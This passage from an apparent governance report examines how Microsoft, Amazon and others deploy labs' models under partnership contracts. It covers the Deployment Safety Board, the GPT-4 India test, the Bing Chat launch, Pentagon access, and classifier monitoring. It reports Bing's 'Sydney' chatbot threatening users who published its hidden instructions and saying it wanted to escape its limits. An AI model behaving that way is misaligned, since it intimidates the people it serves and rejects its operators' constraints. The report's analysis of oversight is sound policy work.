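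The legal effect is unclear too. If guardrails are a condition of the licence, OpenAI could treat Microsoft's use of a post-AGI model without them as unlicensed. If they are only a promise, Microsoft might keep its licence while breaking the promise, and OpenAI would have to seek damages or a court order. It may also be that OpenAI must build the guardrails into a model before Microsoft receives it, in which case Microsoft might owe nothing further. The full contract may well answer this, since lawyers rarely leave a term like "appropriate" entirely undefined in a deal of this size.

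Even a strict clause needs someone willing to enforce it. Customers and the public normally can't enforce a contract between two companies, so that would fall to OpenAI. But Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, and OpenAI had just agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from it. OpenAI might still enforce the clause over an obvious danger, but it seems less likely to do so over a slightly weak filter.

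### Research IP and the models OpenAI keeps to itself

The October terms also covered models that OpenAI never intended to sell. OpenAI separated "research IP" from its other intellectual property and defined it as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. It listed "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example. Microsoft would have rights to research IP until the expert panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

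This distinction is hard to follow, and Lockwood, summarising the deal, also found the terms unclear. "Beyond that", OpenAI wrote, research IP excludes model architecture, weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning models, and Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these. The weights of an internal-only model could therefore count as research IP or be excluded from it. The words "beyond that" suggest that the whole model is research IP, including its weights, and that the exclusions apply to everything else. On the other reading, the weights are excluded, as they are for ordinary models, and Microsoft's rights to them last longer. Microsoft had some right to the model under either reading.

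Under the October terms, if OpenAI had trained a model to speed up its own research and decided it was too dangerous to release, that decision would not by itself have ended Microsoft's rights to the model. People therefore can't safely assume that only OpenAI has a model it hasn't released.

But a right to research IP might let Microsoft study a model's training methods without letting it sell the model on Azure. The companies also didn't announce when OpenAI must hand anything over, or whether it may refuse on safety grounds. The October terms therefore show that Microsoft had a claim on internal models, but not that it held copies of them or could deploy them.

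Microsoft's rights to research IP would expire once the panel verified AGI, but it would keep its rights to models and products. This preserved part of the old exclusion for internal models, because after AGI OpenAI could withhold a system from Microsoft by not releasing it to anyone.

### What changed in April 2026

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement published by Microsoft that Microsoft's licence under the October deal remained exclusive. They also said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement and ended Microsoft's exclusivity. OpenAI could now license the same technology to others and serve all its products on any cloud.

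The April announcement does not mention guardrails, research IP, the expert panel or AGI. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in force, and so did Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Both relied on the statement that OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

That line shows only that AGI no longer affects the payments. Under the October terms, AGI also determined when Microsoft's exclusivity ended, when its rights to research IP expired, when the guardrails phrase began to apply, and how long computing limits would apply to Microsoft's own attempts to build AGI with OpenAI's technology. The April change made the first of these irrelevant, but the other three may have survived. If they did, the companies would still need a way to decide when AGI had arrived.

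| | Original terms and later changes, before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models before AGI | Within Microsoft's licence | Within the licence through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Within the licence through 2032; not exclusive |
| Models after AGI | Outside the licence | Within the licence through 2032, "with appropriate safety guardrails" | No separate mention |
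| OpenAI's research | Microsoft could not use it to build AGI on its own | Microsoft has rights until verified AGI or through 2030; computing limits apply if it uses OpenAI's technology to build AGI | No mention |
| Internal-only models | Not clear from the public accounts | Part of research IP | No mention |
| Who determines AGI | OpenAI's board, with a profit test from 2023 | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | No mention |

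It is unclear whether Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research IP survived the amendment. An amendment normally preserves terms it doesn't mention, and Microsoft would have had little reason to give up a valuable right without getting something in return. But the companies described the continuing licence as one for "models and products", a category they had distinguished from research IP in October. Microsoft would also probably have had reason to tell its investors if it still had rights to OpenAI's secret methods.

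Microsoft's right to OpenAI's internal models probably survived in some form, though this is a guess from a short announcement. If it did, and the AGI cut-off is gone, the right might now last through 2030 even if OpenAI builds AGI. OpenAI would then lose its only announced way of keeping a post-AGI system from Microsoft. If the right lapsed, Microsoft is much less likely to have access to a model that OpenAI withholds from the public.

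On its earnings call for the quarter ending in March 2026, Microsoft told investors that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to reduce costs and improve its evaluation of products. It gave examples from Copilot and from Researcher, a tool whose reasoning it had adapted to the complexity of a user's request. These examples confirm that Microsoft changes how OpenAI's technology behaves in its own products. A contractual duty to retest would matter for such changes, even if they sound like harmless efficiency work.

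### More partners and more contracts

Ending exclusivity also increased the number of companies whose safeguards matter. In February, Microsoft was still the only cloud provider for OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, which let software send requests to a model and handle each one independently. Even stateless requests from a collaboration between OpenAI and Amazon would run on Azure. The April amendment lifted that restriction, and by September Amazon was selling Astra on Bedrock.

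OpenAI's bargaining position may also have changed, though it isn't clear whether it is now stronger or weaker. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, argued that Microsoft could now choose the best models from several labs, while OpenAI had to be the best to attract cloud providers. A lab in that position may hesitate to demand expensive monitoring or a right to inspect. But if one cloud refuses its safety terms, OpenAI can now take a model to another, which was much harder when Azure was exclusive.

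One remaining commercial duty could conflict with a cautious launch. OpenAI's products must come to Azure first, unless Microsoft can't provide the capabilities they need and decides not to. Suppose OpenAI wanted to offer a risky model only through its own service for the first month, so that its staff could watch how customers used it. That plan might breach the agreement if the clause means that Microsoft must be able to sell the model first, but not if it means only that OpenAI's service must run on Azure machines.

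The clause doesn't give Microsoft much power to stop a release either. If Microsoft declined to support a model because it thought the model was unsafe, OpenAI could presumably launch it on another cloud.

Each cloud also has contracts with its customers, and these affect who can act against misuse. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS accept Anthropic's usage policy, so Anthropic has its own grounds for cutting off someone who breaks it. On Bedrock or Azure, if the customer hasn't also accepted the lab's terms, the lab would have to persuade the partner to act, unless its contract with the partner lets it require action.

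### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board is the only joint model safety review that Microsoft and OpenAI have described publicly. Microsoft (2023) gave the fullest account of it in a policy document for that year's AI Safety Summit in the UK. The companies set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required such a review.

Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one would go to the board before its "first release or downstream deployment". Teams from both companies prepared detailed records of how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, drawing on Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI and OpenAI's experience of building models. The records covered attempts to make the model misbehave and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. The board also looked for abilities that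 nobody had yet noticed. The companies had used this process for several models, including GPT-4.

For Bing Chat, the search assistant it built with GPT-4, Microsoft first worked with OpenAI to test the underlying model by attacking it, then had its own experts separately do the same to the finished product. It also added filters, limited the length of conversations and released the product in stages.

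The words "downstream deployment" are the most useful part of this design. On the narrow reading, Microsoft's own framework doesn't cover an OpenAI model that Microsoft sells unchanged. A working joint board would cover it, using thresholds that OpenAI had also accepted. The board might also cover a lightly tuned version, if the companies treated a new version as a new deployment.

But Microsoft described a review, which doesn't necessarily include the power to refuse a launch. In its account of the board, Microsoft doesn't name the members, give the joint thresholds, or explain how members vote, what happens if the companies disagree, or whether one side can stop the other. It does name its president, Brad Smith, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, as leaders of its Responsible AI Council, but that council is internal to Microsoft. Even without a veto, the board could have been useful,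 since staff may look harder for a model's risks when they must write them down for another company. It would have been much less effective against a partner determined to launch, and the recorded breach of the board's process is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

It is also unclear whether the board still operates. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it expected the process to evolve, and the companies left the board out of their joint announcements of October 2025, February 2026 and April 2026. Those announcements were mainly about money, exclusivity and intellectual property, so they could easily have omitted a routine safety committee. But Microsoft can now pursue AGI by itself or with other companies, and each side has published its own framework, so the two companies may have decided that separate reviews were enough. If so, they gave up a joint check on Microsoft's deployments,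 and Microsoft's framework doesn't clearly replace it.

Even an active board would cover only one partnership. Microsoft and OpenAI designed it when Microsoft was the main outside company deploying OpenAI's models, and OpenAI couldn't use a review of Azure's safeguards to determine whether Bedrock's were adequate.

Microsoft also once had a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, less than eight months after getting it, Warren reports in *Microsoft and Apple ditch OpenAI board seats amid regulatory scrutiny*. OpenAI replaced such seats with regular meetings for its closest partners. The seat had let Microsoft observe OpenAI's decisions but did not let OpenAI observe Microsoft's.

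### Whether the attorneys general's conditions reach partners

OpenAI made a different set of binding promises to Delaware and California in October 2025. Both states' attorneys general had reviewed its restructuring because it is a Delaware nonprofit with charitable assets in California. Each agreed not to object, subject to conditions.

Under a memorandum signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee oversees safety at the nonprofit and its "controlled affiliates". Delaware secured the same powers, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

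Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI's business, but OpenAI doesn't control Microsoft. It doesn't control Amazon or Google either, so none of the three is a controlled affiliate. The California memorandum applies only to its parties, OpenAI and the attorney general. The committee therefore can't order Microsoft to repair a filter on Azure or withdraw a version of a model that Microsoft has tuned.

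The conditions can still affect partners indirectly, because OpenAI has to decide whether to supply them with models. The nonprofit and the business must sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the business's "actions relating to safety and security". Delivering a Critical model to Amazon looks like such an action, in which case the committee could withhold approval until Amazon improved its monitoring.

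Similarly, on safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI's business must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If they were deciding whether Bedrock was safe enough for Astra, they would have to ignore the expected revenue from Amazon. That is a stricter test than most companies' directors face, though an outsider would find it very hard to prove that the revenue had influenced them.

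Both points depend on what counts as "safety and security". Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase and had revealed nothing about the contract that gives the committee its right of approval. OpenAI could treat the release of a new model as a safety decision but a distribution deal for the same model as ordinary business. The coalition wants to know whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and the same question is worth asking about its contracts with cloud companies.

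There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He reported no pushback. It is unclear from the coalition's account of his testimony whether any of those delays concerned a partner's safeguards. The coalition found no public sign that the nonprofit had dedicated staff for overseeing the business. Part-time directors would struggle to check OpenAI's own monitoring, and would find Amazon's even harder to check.

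The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now known, has since appointed a technical member to the committee, Paul Christiano, who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The foundation describes the committee's remit as safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI", which again does not extend beyond the company.

The committee's decisions could also conflict with the Microsoft licence. If the committee halted a release, OpenAI would have to keep the model off the market, but Microsoft might claim a right to it under the licence. Microsoft isn't a party to the California memorandum and could argue that the halt didn't affect its rights. The companies could have avoided this by making the licence subject to the committee's decisions. OpenAI announced the new Microsoft agreement the day after the date on the California memorandum, so they had the opportunity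 to include such a term, but they didn't mention one.

California has few formal ways to learn of a problem like this in advance. OpenAI's nonprofit must give the California Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before consenting to certain major changes, such as a change of control or of the business's mission. A new licence or cloud deal isn't one of these changes. The attorney general can ask about partners at the quarterly meetings that senior executives must attend, and can take a dispute over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court. A determined official could use these powers to ask how OpenAI vets Amazon and Microsoft.

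### What remains confidential

Outsiders have learned about these agreements mostly from summaries and litigation. In 2023 Musk arranged for his lawyer to visit OpenAI's headquarters and read documents about its relationship with Microsoft, according to messages described by The Verge. The companies' 2019 contract became public through his lawsuit, seven years after they signed it.

Microsoft attached the companies' blog post about the October 2025 agreement as an exhibit to a securities report. It "furnished" the post instead of filing it, a common choice that exposes a company to less liability if a statement turns out to be misleading. The post is good evidence of the main terms, but it was never meant to be a full account of either side's safety duties. The April announcement is even shorter.

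The most useful missing pieces are fairly small and include the definition of "appropriate safety guardrails", any surviving clause on research IP, and the provisions on who may suspend whom after a safety failure. It would also help to have the Deployment Safety Board's rules and thresholds and to know whether the board still meets. On OpenAI's side, the coalition has asked for the contract language on the safety committee's approval right and for the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority.

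Companies have good reasons to hide prices, computing capacity and details that would help someone steal a model, but those reasons don't apply to most of these clauses. OpenAI and Microsoft could publish who judges the guardrails without revealing what either pays the other, although doing so would embarrass them if the judge were weak or there were none.

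## Recorded cases of partners acting outside the lab's rules

Three episodes from 2022 and 2023, all involving Microsoft and OpenAI, provide most of the public evidence of what a partner does when its plans conflict with a lab's rules or advice. Only the first, a test of GPT-4 in India, looks like a breach of a process that Microsoft had agreed to. Microsoft reportedly ignored OpenAI's advice when it launched Bing Chat, though it was probably free to do so. It applied its own terms when it sold OpenAI's models to the Pentagon, and OpenAI's ban on military use may never have covered those sales.

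### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI's joint process required the Deployment Safety Board to review a powerful new model before its first release or downstream deployment. In 2022, Microsoft quietly tested a new version of Bing on users in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release until March 2023.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April 2024, made the allegation public that June. In a New York Times story that NZ Herald reprinted, he said he had been told that Microsoft ran the test without the joint board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

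Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied that the India tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, and that a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it. OpenAI's spokesperson replied in general terms that the company was proud of its safety record.

The allegation looked fairly weak at the time because Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him and Microsoft had flatly denied it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint in the story.

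*India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), from the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, reports that Microsoft confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The confirmation came after Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in The New Yorker in early April 2026. The reporters conducted more than 100 interviews, according to the Madhyamam article, and drew on memos that OpenAI staff had compiled about Altman, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes.

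A month later, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the joint board evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026).

Microsoft had also commented on the India tests in February 2023, when reporters asked about "Sydney", the name its chatbot kept giving itself. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes the company's reply, which the table compares with the two later statements.

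| Date | Microsoft's position | Could the India test have used GPT-4? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which Microsoft began testing in India in late 2020 | Yes, if Microsoft switched to GPT-4 later |
| June 2024 | The India tests used no OpenAI models | No |
| April 2026, according to Madhyamam | Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing in India | Yes |

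The first statement may have been true but incomplete. The second contradicts the third. Shaw might have been misinformed, or might have been thinking of an earlier round of tests, but anyone who relied on his denial had the wrong answer for nearly two years.

It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test in advance. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI had advised against it, but its leadership did not know of the deployment at the time. These claims are hard to reconcile, because someone at OpenAI must have known of the plan in order to advise against it. The account may confuse the test with the later launch of Bing Chat, when OpenAI reportedly gave a similar warning.

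thezvi gives a different version in *OpenAI #12*, a blog post openly critical of Altman. Summarising reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, thezvi writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test without the joint board's approval. If that is right, the head of the lab helped to waive the lab's own rule, and blaming only the partner would be unfair. The accounts agree that the joint board had not approved the test and that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about it.

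Microsoft might also argue that the rule was different in 2022. Shaw referred to "a predecessor" of the safety board, and the wording about downstream deployment comes from a document Microsoft published in October 2023. But the same document dates the joint board's processes to 2021, so some form of joint review existed before the test. A small trial might not have counted as a release under an older version of the rules, but that seems a weak excuse if members of the public were using the model without knowing what it was.

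### Complaints that Microsoft missed

On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot Sydney had become rude after being compared with a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly replied that nobody would listen and that "you are irrelevant and doomed." Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble those that users in the United States saw three months later.

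Semafor reported in February 2023 that another user had written that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative on the forum did not seem to understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing. That month Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive who ran advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

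The posts don't show whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4 or an earlier model. Either way, Microsoft had a written warning about the chatbot's behaviour on its own website, and the executive responsible did not know about it when the product launched. If Kokotajlo's account is right, the joint board learned of the test only from reports of bad behaviour, so it had no chance to object in advance. Microsoft's own monitoring also missed complaints that its users had posted in public.

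### What OpenAI's directors heard

Tasha McCauley, then a director of OpenAI, heard about the India test when an employee pulled her aside as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it, according to a passage from the New Yorker investigation that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine that the episode "just was kind of completely ignored". The passage calls the model an early version of ChatGPT rather than GPT-4, which is probably loose wording.

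In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the joint board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from Hagey's book on OpenAI. It is unclear what the enhancements were, or whether Microsoft used the two that lacked approval.

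Microsoft may have done nothing wrong with these enhancements. They matter because OpenAI's directors were best placed to object if Microsoft ignored the joint board, and the directors relied on Altman to tell them what the joint board had decided. A director who believed the joint board had approved all three features would have had no reason to ask about any of them.

OpenAI may also have skipped the joint review. Mira Murati, its former technology chief, testified about a new model in a video deposition for *Musk v. Altman*. According to AI Directory, she said Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal team had decided the model did not need to go to the safety board. The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, OpenAI's head lawyer denied saying this. In thezvi's view, the decision to skip the review was "not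 crazy", and the main problem was the alleged lie about the lawyer.

At trial, David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance hired by Musk's lawyers, was asked to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and misled others about whether it needed one. Schizer said a board could not accept that conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. His opinion is about directors' duties and is not evidence of what Altman did.

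OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023. Discovering the India test strengthened their resolve, according to Business Today (2025), but they had many other grievances. They had been surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. McCauley testified that their concerns included his resistance to oversight, his alleged lies and complaints from senior staff. In thezvi's view, the dispute was about ordinary misconduct by a chief executive, not AI safety.

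Altman returned within days, and McCauley resigned. Microsoft gained its observer seat on OpenAI's board soon afterwards. Neither company has disclosed any penalty to Microsoft for the India test. AI Directory reports that in a blog post on 11 April 2026, after the New Yorker investigation, Altman acknowledged mistakes that included avoiding conflict during the 2023 dispute.

### The launch of Bing Chat

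Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. Four months later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to slow down. According to HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, the Journal's sources said OpenAI had warned of "the perils of rushing to integrate OpenAI’s technology without training it more".

OpenAI warned Microsoft that it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange responses of a Bing chatbot built on an unreleased version of GPT-4, according to Lokmat Times (2023). TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* says that Microsoft went ahead anyway and that the responses were much as OpenAI had predicted.

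The two companies were also competing. Business Standard reported that OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice before it began testing ChatGPT in public, as Microsoft was starting to put OpenAI's models into Bing. Some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing, according to Lokmat Times. Microsoft may therefore, understandably, have suspected that OpenAI had commercial reasons for advising it to wait. Such suspicion is a problem for any arrangement in which a lab gives safety advice to a company that sells a rival product.

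Microsoft doesn't seem to have broken a rule here. Shaw said in 2024 that the first release based on GPT-4 had passed a joint review, and Microsoft's 2023 document lists GPT-4 among the models the joint board reviewed. This is compatible with the Journal's report if the reviewers approved the launch while others at OpenAI wanted more time. The joint review may also have looked mainly for severe dangers, in which case a chatbot that was merely rude and unreliable could have passed.

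Within days, users found that long conversations could turn hostile or bizarre. In the best-known example, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the limits of a search engine, and that it was in love with him. It also threatened some users who had published its hidden instructions or criticised it.

Jordi Ribas, the Microsoft vice president in charge of search, acknowledged the problem and blamed very long sessions, which he said could confuse the model. Within about two weeks of the launch, Microsoft made two sensible changes. It capped conversations, at first at five turns, and had Bing decline questions about its feelings.

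Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But Gupta had apparently discovered them in November, during Microsoft's own test. Microsoft also wrote in its 2023 document that, before the preview, it had asked testers to look for problems in Bing Chat through ordinary use, without trying to attack it. Those testers either missed the behaviour or found it and didn't persuade anyone to delay the preview.

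The episode may have had a lasting effect on later models, because so many people wrote about Sydney that the text became part of the material companies use to train them. Microsoft could cap conversations in Bing, but it couldn't remove that text from the internet. In 2024 someone got the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to imitate Sydney ranting about Roose. In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi argues that the deployment plausibly affected all later AI systems, but this claim is hard to test and probably overstated.

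### Which version of GPT-4 Bing used

Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that anyone who had used the new Bing in the previous five weeks had used an early version of GPT-4. *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* (Morris, 2023) reported this along with OpenAI's statement that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before its own release. That work must have begun around September 2022, so the India test in late 2022 probably took place while it was under way. Bing Chat launched about five weeks before OpenAI released the finished model.

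In OpenAI's internal tests, the finished GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. That figure doesn't apply to Bing's version, which came earlier and was trained differently.

The forum theory that Microsoft separately tuned an earlier copy of OpenAI's model is still a guess. It rests mainly on behaviour that OpenAI's own chatbots did not share, such as Bing Chat's tendency to repeat itself. The theory is plausible, and a copy from about August 2022 would fit the dates. But published accounts disagree about whether the model had been trained on human feedback, then OpenAI's main method for teaching its models to behave.

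Microsoft released an earlier version of GPT-4 than the one OpenAI later sold. The evidence doesn't show that Microsoft removed safety training OpenAI had already done. But if Microsoft tuned the model separately, OpenAI's months of safety work on its own version may have done little to protect Bing's users.

### The Pentagon's access through Azure

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". In March 2026, Wired reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had nevertheless experimented with OpenAI's models in 2023 through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service.

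Microsoft confirmed part of this. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, a Microsoft spokesperson told Wired that US government customers could use Azure OpenAI from 2023, under Microsoft's own terms. The spokesperson gave no exact date for the Pentagon's access, but said that approval for top-secret work came only in 2025.

In 2024, The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* reported that Microsoft had begun selling GPT-4 to defence customers in June 2023, about seven months before OpenAI dropped its ban on military use.

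The headline's word "workaround" suggests that someone evaded a rule, but Microsoft's answer implies that there was no rule to evade, because customers who bought the model from Microsoft accepted Microsoft's terms. Microsoft is probably right about the contract, unless its agreement with OpenAI required it to pass on the military ban, and neither company has published such a term. OpenAI might also have known about the sales and been content with them, since Microsoft was its largest backer and was selling the product openly.

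Someone who read OpenAI's usage policies in the summer of 2023 would have concluded that the military could not use GPT-4, but the ban applied only to customers who bought from OpenAI directly. Of the three cases, this one shows the wider problem most clearly, because it doesn't depend on anyone having broken a promise. It also involved an ordinary usage policy, which a lab can state much more simply than a capability threshold.

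The harm, if any, is hard to assess. Wired's sources described experiments, and the Pentagon may have been summarising documents. The Intercept obtained a more informative document, written in September 2024, after OpenAI had lifted the ban. In it, US Africa Command justified buying Azure services directly from Microsoft without considering other vendors, and listed OpenAI's tools among the features it considered "essential" to its mission. The purchase was worth less than $15 million. The document included little detail about how the command would use the tools.

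Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety evaluator for OpenAI, called Africa Command's plan to use OpenAI's models for data analysis "extremely alarming" because such models often make things up. When The Intercept asked OpenAI about the purchase, its spokesperson said the company had no partnership with Africa Command and referred questions to Microsoft, which had sold the model and did not immediately respond. Neither company explained what safeguards applied.

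OpenAI has since become a military supplier itself. In June 2025 it announced a Pentagon pilot worth up to $200 million, and in early 2026 it agreed to provide models for classified systems. Those models may have been less restricted than its public ones. The Intercept (2026) reported in September that an OpenAI contract document referred to "Mission Models" for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". A Defense Department spokesperson replied that the phrase did not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. That does not rule out an earlier contract that included the phrase or a current one with similar wording.

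This later history weakens one worry about partners, that a careful lab will lose control of its model to a careless cloud company. By 2026 OpenAI was selling directly to the Pentagon, which its 2023 policy had excluded, possibly on looser terms than Microsoft's. A rule requiring Microsoft to copy OpenAI's policies would have denied the Pentagon access in 2023 but might have let it do more in 2026.

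### A partner that added safeguards

Partners can also be stricter than the lab. Microsoft's 2023 document describes a modest example involving Llama 2, which Meta had released with downloadable weights. When Microsoft offered the model on Azure, it turned on its own content safety system by default to catch deliberate misuse and mistakes by the model.

Azure's customers therefore got a protection that people who downloaded the weights had to add themselves. But the filter was only a default, which customers can usually change, and anyone who disliked it could get the same model elsewhere. The account comes from a document Microsoft wrote to impress a government, so it is decent evidence that Microsoft offered the filter but doesn't show how well the filter worked.

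Microsoft also described a second safety review for OpenAI's models, which it ran alone after the joint board had reviewed the model itself. This second review tested the finished product, including its filters and other protections. That is sensible, because a model that behaves well in a lab's tests can behave badly inside a search engine. But Bing Chat had gone through extensive testing of this sort and still launched with problems that users found within days.

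The Llama 2 case may better represent cloud companies' incentives. A large company that sells to banks and hospitals has good commercial reasons to filter a model whose developer provides no filter. Those reasons are weaker when the company is trying to beat a rival to market, as Microsoft was with Bing.

### How much weight the cases can bear

These cases all come from one partnership, and the ones that reflect badly on Microsoft took place within about a year of each other. They don't show how often partners ignore labs, because nobody outside the companies knows how many launches went through the joint board without trouble. They also are not evidence of how Amazon or Google behaved. Those companies may have behaved better, or their staff may have had fewer reasons to talk to reporters.

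The India test became public through unusual events. OpenAI's directors fell out with its chief executive, a departing researcher was willing to give up about $1.7 million in equity to remain free to criticise the company, and a billionaire sued. Without these events, Microsoft's denial might still be uncontradicted. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that few occurred, particularly in partnerships that have never been through a lawsuit.

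The sources are also less independent than their number suggests. The Journal and Wired relied on unnamed sources for their main claims about Bing Chat and the Pentagon. Kokotajlo, Hilton, McCauley and Campbell gave their names, but all had left OpenAI, and several had fallen out with its leadership. Campbell was a witness for Musk, who wanted to show that OpenAI had neglected safety. Some of them may have learned of the India test from the same colleagues. Microsoft's reported confirmation is stronger evidence than another former employee's recollection would be, because it was against the company's interest and contradicted its earlier denial.

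The models in these cases were also far less dangerous than today's. An unfinished GPT-4 could insult or upset users and invent facts, and Microsoft could fix much of that after launch by shortening conversations. Amazon now sells GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity. If a partner tested a model like that on the public without the agreed safety review, an attacker could do serious damage in the time Microsoft took to notice the complaints about Sydney.

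## Who runs the filters and sees the logs when a partner sells the model

Microsoft's staff missed the early complaints about Sydney on the company's own support forum. Cloud companies now screen requests automatically and often keep copies to check for misuse, but the lab that built the model may not be involved. Claude Fable is Anthropic's most capable generally available line of models. AWS monitors its use on Bedrock, Google does much of the monitoring on Google Cloud, and Anthropic does the monitoring when Microsoft sells the models.

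### Safeguards inside and outside the model

A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, so they stay with it on any platform, and Anthropic treats them as a baseline. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections that work outside the model, and someone has to set these up on every platform that sells the model.

The most important filters are real-time classifiers, separate AI models that check prompts and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its classifiers covered only biological weapons at first and required a moderate amount of extra computing. A lab can hand over its classifiers with the model, but the partner then has to run them on every request and keep them up to date.

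Anthropic also runs slower checks on stored conversations. They can't stop an answer the user already has, but they can be more accurate because nobody is waiting for them to finish. They can't work if the company has promised to delete everything immediately.

When Anthropic learns of a new attack on the classifiers, it generates similar examples and retrains the classifiers on them, aiming to finish within days or weeks. If the attack happens on Bedrock, AWS first has to notice it and give Anthropic enough detail to build a fix.

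Anthropic said in 2025 that its classifiers and its rules for trusted customers were the same on every platform. It said the checks on stored conversations and the rapid fixes also ran everywhere, "with some technical implementation differences". Those differences could be trivial, or they could determine whether anyone notices a slow attack.

### A request to Anthropic directly

A security engineer at an insurance company might ask Claude Fable 5.2 to look for weaknesses in the company's login system. This is ordinary work, but a criminal could send the same request.

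If the company buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic checks that the request comes from a valid account, but that doesn't establish who is typing. *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) describes a "near-total absence of identity infrastructure" around frontier AI systems. Anthropic is stricter with its Mythos models, which share Fable's underlying model but have fewer safeguards, and lets only approved partners use them.

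The classifiers then read the request. When Fable 5 launched in June, they could block questions about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to the older Opus 4.8, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. The engineer might then get a weaker model's answer, though Anthropic said requests were rerouted this way in under 5 percent of sessions. The company can't turn the classifiers off, but Anthropic can exempt vetted customers from some of them.

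Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff can't read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in some cases, such as when automated systems flag something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years. If the reviewers find misuse, Anthropic can act against the account itself.

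### The same request on Bedrock

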